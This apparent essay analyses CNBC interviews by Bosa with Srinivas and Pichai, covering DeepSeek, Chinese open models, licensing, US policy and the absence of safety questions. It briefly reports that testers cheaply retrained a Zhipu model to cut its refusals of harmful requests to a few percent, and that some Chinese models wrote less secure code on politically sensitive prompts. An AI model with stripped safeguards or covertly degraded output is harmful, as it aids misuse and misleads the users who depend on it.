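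"All developers" was too strong, however. The newsletter Interconnects points out that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and that many people still pay for those models. Among top models, the price advantage has also shrunk from the tenfold gap between V3 and GPT-4o. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but no cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

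Chinese policy makes Srinivas's worry about the ecosystem more plausible. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They hoped foreign users would find Chinese technology hard to leave.

### Who controls a downloaded model

Bosa recalled that when Llama was spreading, people asked whether they should trust Mark Zuckerberg, and said the question now was whether to trust China. Srinivas replied that they should trust open source. She then asked whether it matters that a model is Chinese if it is open. He said that in one sense it does not, because anyone who runs the weights on their own computer controls the model. But he did not want American talent to rely on other countries' software, and he warned that developers "can always change the license".

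Changing a licence has little effect on weights people already have. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it with very few conditions. Stricter terms for a later model would not cancel that permission, and DeepSeek cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. Users of closed models have less protection. Axios reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic cut off everyone's access to them.

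New licence terms can still keep users from getting better models, and a downloaded model falls behind within months. Some newer Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The Chinese government could also restrict access. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, exempting technology already released as open source, AsiaOne reports. That summer, officials had discussed with Alibaba and other companies whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

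How much this would hurt a company depends on how easily it can switch models. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. DoorDash's answer suggests that models are usually much easier to remove than that equipment, but a company has to know it is using them, and it may not. Cursor's users learned where Composer 2 came from only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

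Srinivas's first point, that whoever runs the weights is in charge, is true of where the data goes and when the model changes. But the weights are billions of numbers, and no one can tell just by reading them which texts a developer used or which answers it discouraged, so users have to test the model. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A normal coding test would probably miss this.

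Srinivas told Bosa that Perplexity was already starting to use DeepSeek's V3 model, and could either pay DeepSeek for access or host the weights itself. After R1 came out, Perplexity ran it on servers outside China. In February 2025 it released R1 1776, a version retrained to answer questions that the original avoided or answered with the Chinese government's line. No customer could have done that with a closed model. But Perplexity's team first had to list about 300 censored topics, and this method can only correct problems that someone has thought to look for.

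Others can use the same freedom to remove safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, testers retrained the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu for an estimated $4,400, cutting its refusal rate on harmful test requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had called it the open model most capable of cyberattacks. Srinivas did not discuss this risk with Bosa. The risk also applies to American open models, so outcompeting China would not remove it.

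### Better American models, or a ban?

Srinivas expected Meta to regain the lead. He told Bosa that it would build a better open model than V3 and call it "Llama 4 or 3 point something". This was reasonable, because Llama 3.1 405B had been closer to the best closed models at its release than R1 was. He was right about the release and the name, but when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it claimed only that its Maverick model was comparable to V3 in reasoning and coding, the skills that had made DeepSeek famous, with fewer than half as many active parameters. R1 had already shifted the competition to reasoning. By late 2026 the best American open model came from Amazon.

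Srinivas also thought OpenAI would probably not be the company to release an open equivalent of GPT-4o. OpenAI did release open-weight models in August 2025, and Altman gave a reason similar to Srinivas's warning. He told reporters that without the models, "the world was gonna be mostly built on Chinese open-source models", according to Fortune (2025).

American policy now combines Srinivas's remedy, building American open models, with the one he played down, restricting Chinese models. The House chairmen want a national programme to build open-weight models and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, Smalley reports. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the government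 not to cut off access to Chinese models, saying the loss would make American companies less competitive, according to Chen and Li.

A ban would be easier to justify if American developers had an equally good open model to switch to. When the committees published their findings on 20 November, the highest-ranked American open model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon released Ergo's weights eleven days later, giving developers a much stronger American option, but it was still about three months behind Kimi.

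## Safety, and how Bosa questions her guests

Bosa asked Srinivas whether Americans should trust a Chinese model. But she asked nothing about AI causing accidents, people misusing it or its developers losing control of it, either in Coconote's text of that interview or in CNBC's transcript of her 2024 interview with Pichai. The table counts each turn in which she asked something as one question. The Srinivas figures are approximate because Coconote's text does not mark who is speaking.

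| Pichai, May 2024 | Questions | Srinivas, January 2025 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Astra and the year ahead | 7 | China and DeepSeek | 8 |
| The search product | 4 | Closed labs and their moats | 7 |
| Advertising, clicks and business model | 4 | Perplexity | 4 |
| Costs and chips | 3 | Open models | 3 |
| Rivals | 3 | Capital spending | 2 |
| YouTube data | 2 | | |
| Accidents, misuse or loss of control | 0 | Accidents, misuse or loss of control | 0 |
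| Total | 23 | Total | about 24 |

Some questions could go in a different row. For example, Bosa's question about how Google would win the next phase of AI covered both rivals and Astra. None of the questions is about safety, however they are sorted.

### Safety in the DeepSeek film

The film mentions AI safety by name once. Bosa says in her narration that OpenAI and Anthropic have "detailed charters and constitutions", and points to the sections on safety and responsibility. DeepSeek's website had only a two-sentence mission statement about curiosity, long-term thinking and the "mystery of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can). Bosa adds that CNBC tried several times to reach DeepSeek and got no reply.

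Her point was how little anyone knew about DeepSeek. The comparison is weak evidence about whose models were safer, since a company may ignore the principles it publishes or test carefully without publishing any. The film includes no safety test results for any lab.

The film spends longer on censorship. Bosa explains that Chinese models must embody "core socialist values", and cites studies in which models from Tencent and Alibaba censored the Tiananmen Square massacre and denied human rights abuses. She warns that if American developers adopt such models, the distortions could spread to ordinary apps. Her concern was reasonable, and Perplexity later had to retrain R1 for this reason. But it is about what a government wants a model to say, and models from any country can also give dangerous instructions or act against their users' wishes.

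### The race as the main risk

Bosa began by asking Srinivas to describe "the AI race between China and the U.S." and what was at stake. He talked about China's weaker chips, and only later said the danger was American developers building on Chinese models. Bosa herself described the stakes more broadly, saying people talked as though whoever dominated AI would dominate the economy and the world.

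This way of asking assumes that the main risk is losing to China. If so, a better American model makes everyone in America safer, and Srinivas's advice to outcompete China makes sense. But if the main risk is that people lose control of very capable AI or use it to make weapons, faster progress in America could make things worse. Free model weights, which help in a race by attracting developers, also raise a safety concern because users can remove the safeguards.

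An interview about AI competition can also cover safety. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Schneider (2025) discussed DeepSeek with Amodei less than two weeks after CNBC published its film. The topics listed for the episode by ChinaTalk, Schneider's podcast and newsletter, include export controls, whether a race was inevitable, and how readily DeepSeek's model gave information about bioweapons. Amodei said that the model had done worse than any other Anthropic had tested for this, though he did not think current models were dangerous in that way yet. He had a commercial reason to criticise a rival, but the model was downloadable, so anyone could have tested his claim.

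Bosa had good reasons for her choices. Her viewers wanted to know what the news meant for companies they might own shares in. Pichai had just announced the biggest change to Google Search in years, and she asked him 23 questions in about ten minutes, under half a minute for each question and answer. Time was less of a constraint in the Srinivas interview, which Bosa said lasted more than 30 minutes, but he did not run a lab that trained frontier models.

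CNBC covered safety elsewhere. Arjun Kharpal and Tom Chitty discussed safety standards with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark on the podcast *Beyond the Valley*, according to MIT News. CSET's *Two AI experts on the full spectrum surrounding the technology* (2026) records a discussion with the CSET researcher Helen Toner at CNBC's summit for chief executives. Bosa's focus on business and China was also fairly normal for the channel. When Julia Boorstin interviewed Altman in July 2026, the clips CNBC (2026) promoted included one on the efficiency of OpenAI's new model and another on how good Chinese open models had become.

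The case against her choice of questions is that safety affects investors too. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. Pichai told Bosa in 2024 that people really value "accurate, trustworthy information". She asked what he was telling advertisers rather than how often AI Overviews got things wrong. Within two weeks, AI Overviews had advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, and Google had to restrict when the overviews appeared.

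When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it listed the end of humanity among the risks to prospective shareholders, Fortune reported. A month earlier, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside OpenAI about how fast the race could safely go. It also quoted someone who thought Anthropic was trying its best but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means getting AI to do what people intend. Bosa's interview with Schneider shows that safety was already part of the DeepSeek story in January 2025.

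### Lab leaders on safety

Two interviews are too few to show that Bosa never asked a lab leader about safety. She devoted a March 2026 episode to abandoned safety promises, although its featured guest, Alex Bores, was a lawmaker. Other CNBC journalists interviewed Amodei at Davos in 2026 and Altman that July. CNBC also made a film about Anthropic. Stellar Moments' *How Anthropic Turned Safety into a Business Advantage* (2026) summarises the film without naming the interviewer, so there is no basis for crediting it to Bosa.

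### When a follow-up works

Bosa is most effective when she asks short, specific follow-up questions. In their 2022 interview, Pichai told her that Google provided its Android phone software for free. She asked whether he meant free to the consumer, and he said it was free to phone makers too. When she then pointed out that app developers' fees made this possible, he agreed. "That is part of our business model. Yeah," he said, according to CNBC.

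She was less successful when she asked Pichai about China in the same interview. Bosa, who had lived there, asked whether it was a double standard that TikTok could grow freely in America while China blocked American companies. Pichai talked about privacy and children's safety. She asked whether lawmakers should be harder on China, and he said he believed in an open internet. Her second question was clearer than her first, but she was still asking for a political opinion, which he could easily avoid giving.

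The 2024 exchange about YouTube went better. *The New York Times* had reported that OpenAI transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. Bosa asked Pichai whether he would sue. He said it was a question for OpenAI, and that Google would "sort it out". She then asked whether Google was doing anything to find out if OpenAI had broken its terms. Pichai said Google had processes for that, but added, "I'm not exactly familiar." Her second question was about Google's own actions, and his answer suggests he was not following the matter closely.

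Bosa then went back to Project Astra. She could have asked about another claim in the same *Times* article, that Google had also transcribed YouTube videos for its own models, possibly infringing their creators' copyright. That claim might help explain why Pichai did not want to talk about suing.

### More searches or more clicks

Bosa's question about clicks was probably her most important one for website owners. Liz Reid, who leads Google Search, had said that AI Overviews made people search more. Bosa asked Pichai whether they led to "more or less clicks". He replied that usage was up and that Google had increased traffic to other sites year on year. That didn't answer the question, because total traffic can rise even if each search sends fewer people to other sites. Bosa then moved on to Google's business model.

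The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary, and in 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits. Part of the difference may come from the searches themselves, since Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer can settle.

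Google disputed Pew's methods, and said in August 2025 that total clicks from search to websites were about the same as a year earlier. Both could be right, because only about 18 percent of the searches in Pew's study produced a summary. If summaries caused the whole difference in ordinary clicks, clicks per 100 searches would fall from 15 to about 13.7, and 9 percent more searches would make up for the loss. But the extra clicks would not necessarily go to the sites that had lost them. A site that mostly answers simple questions could lose many of its readers while Google's total stayed the same.

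### A promise about Project Astra

Bosa pressed Pichai harder on Project Astra, the camera assistant. He said it would come to Gemini "sometime this year". She asked if that was fast enough when OpenAI had shown a similar demo the day before and people were already using some of its features. Pichai said he didn't think OpenAI had shipped the demo to its users. He was right about the live voice and video, although OpenAI had begun to release the underlying model.

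At the end of the interview, Bosa asked what he hoped to accomplish in a year. He said that people would take things like Astra for granted. She asked whether he meant a wide rollout, and he said, "Yes, absolutely." He also said yes when she asked whether it would reach beyond the United States, but he called a billion users an aspiration. Bosa got him to turn a vague hope into a promise with a deadline and to separate it from the more ambitious goal of a billion users.

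Google missed its first target, the end of 2024. OpenAI released live video first, to paying ChatGPT users that December. Google met the one-year deadline but released the feature under another name. In April 2025 it made camera sharing free for Android users in Gemini Live, the app's voice mode, and at I/O in May it extended the feature to iPhones. Gemini had about 400 million monthly users at the time, well short of a billion, and not all of them would have used the camera. The glasses that had impressed Bosa in the demo were still prototypes.

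### What Musk said about China

Bosa's longer questions sometimes contained claims that her guest could dispute. She told Srinivas that Elon Musk and others "say that China can't catch up" because the stakes were too big, and asked if he was worried about what China had shown it could do. Srinivas said he did not know if Musk had ever said that. Bosa said she meant the threat from China.

She probably meant that China must not be allowed to catch up, which fits her remark about the stakes, but Srinivas thought she was predicting that it wouldn't. The correction was useful, because predicting that China will fail is nearly the opposite of warning that it might succeed. But it took up the start of his answer, and he never said directly whether he was worried. A simple "Are you worried?" would have been harder to avoid.

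### Srinivas's interest in cheap models

In the same answer, Srinivas said people should separate what Altman says about China from "what is in his self-interest". This was good advice, because OpenAI could benefit if the government treated Chinese competition as a threat. Bosa did not ask Srinivas how his own interests might affect his views.

She had introduced him to viewers as an expert who was "model-agnostic". That was accurate in that Perplexity could use models from different companies, but he was not neutral, because Perplexity pays for most of the models it uses and gains when they get cheaper. In the film, a speaker who is almost certainly Kai-Fu Lee says that someone building an app like Perplexity could pay OpenAI $4.40 per million tokens or use his company's model for 10 cents.

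Srinivas was open about this. He argued for most of the interview that models were becoming commodities and that America should not put all its energy into banning Chinese ones. Near the end, Bosa told him that his decision not to train a model made him look "very, very smart", and he said, "we benefit a lot from model commoditization". She then asked how advertisers were responding to Perplexity.

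Some of his interests conflicted. Nvidia, which earns more when AI companies buy more chips, had invested in Perplexity. Bosa mentioned that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, was a fan of the product, but did not say explicitly that Nvidia owned part of Perplexity.

Readers can check much of what Srinivas said about V3 against DeepSeek's technical report, so his interests matter mainly for his views on policy, which the report can't settle. Bosa could have asked whether he would still oppose a focus on bans if Perplexity trained and sold its own models.
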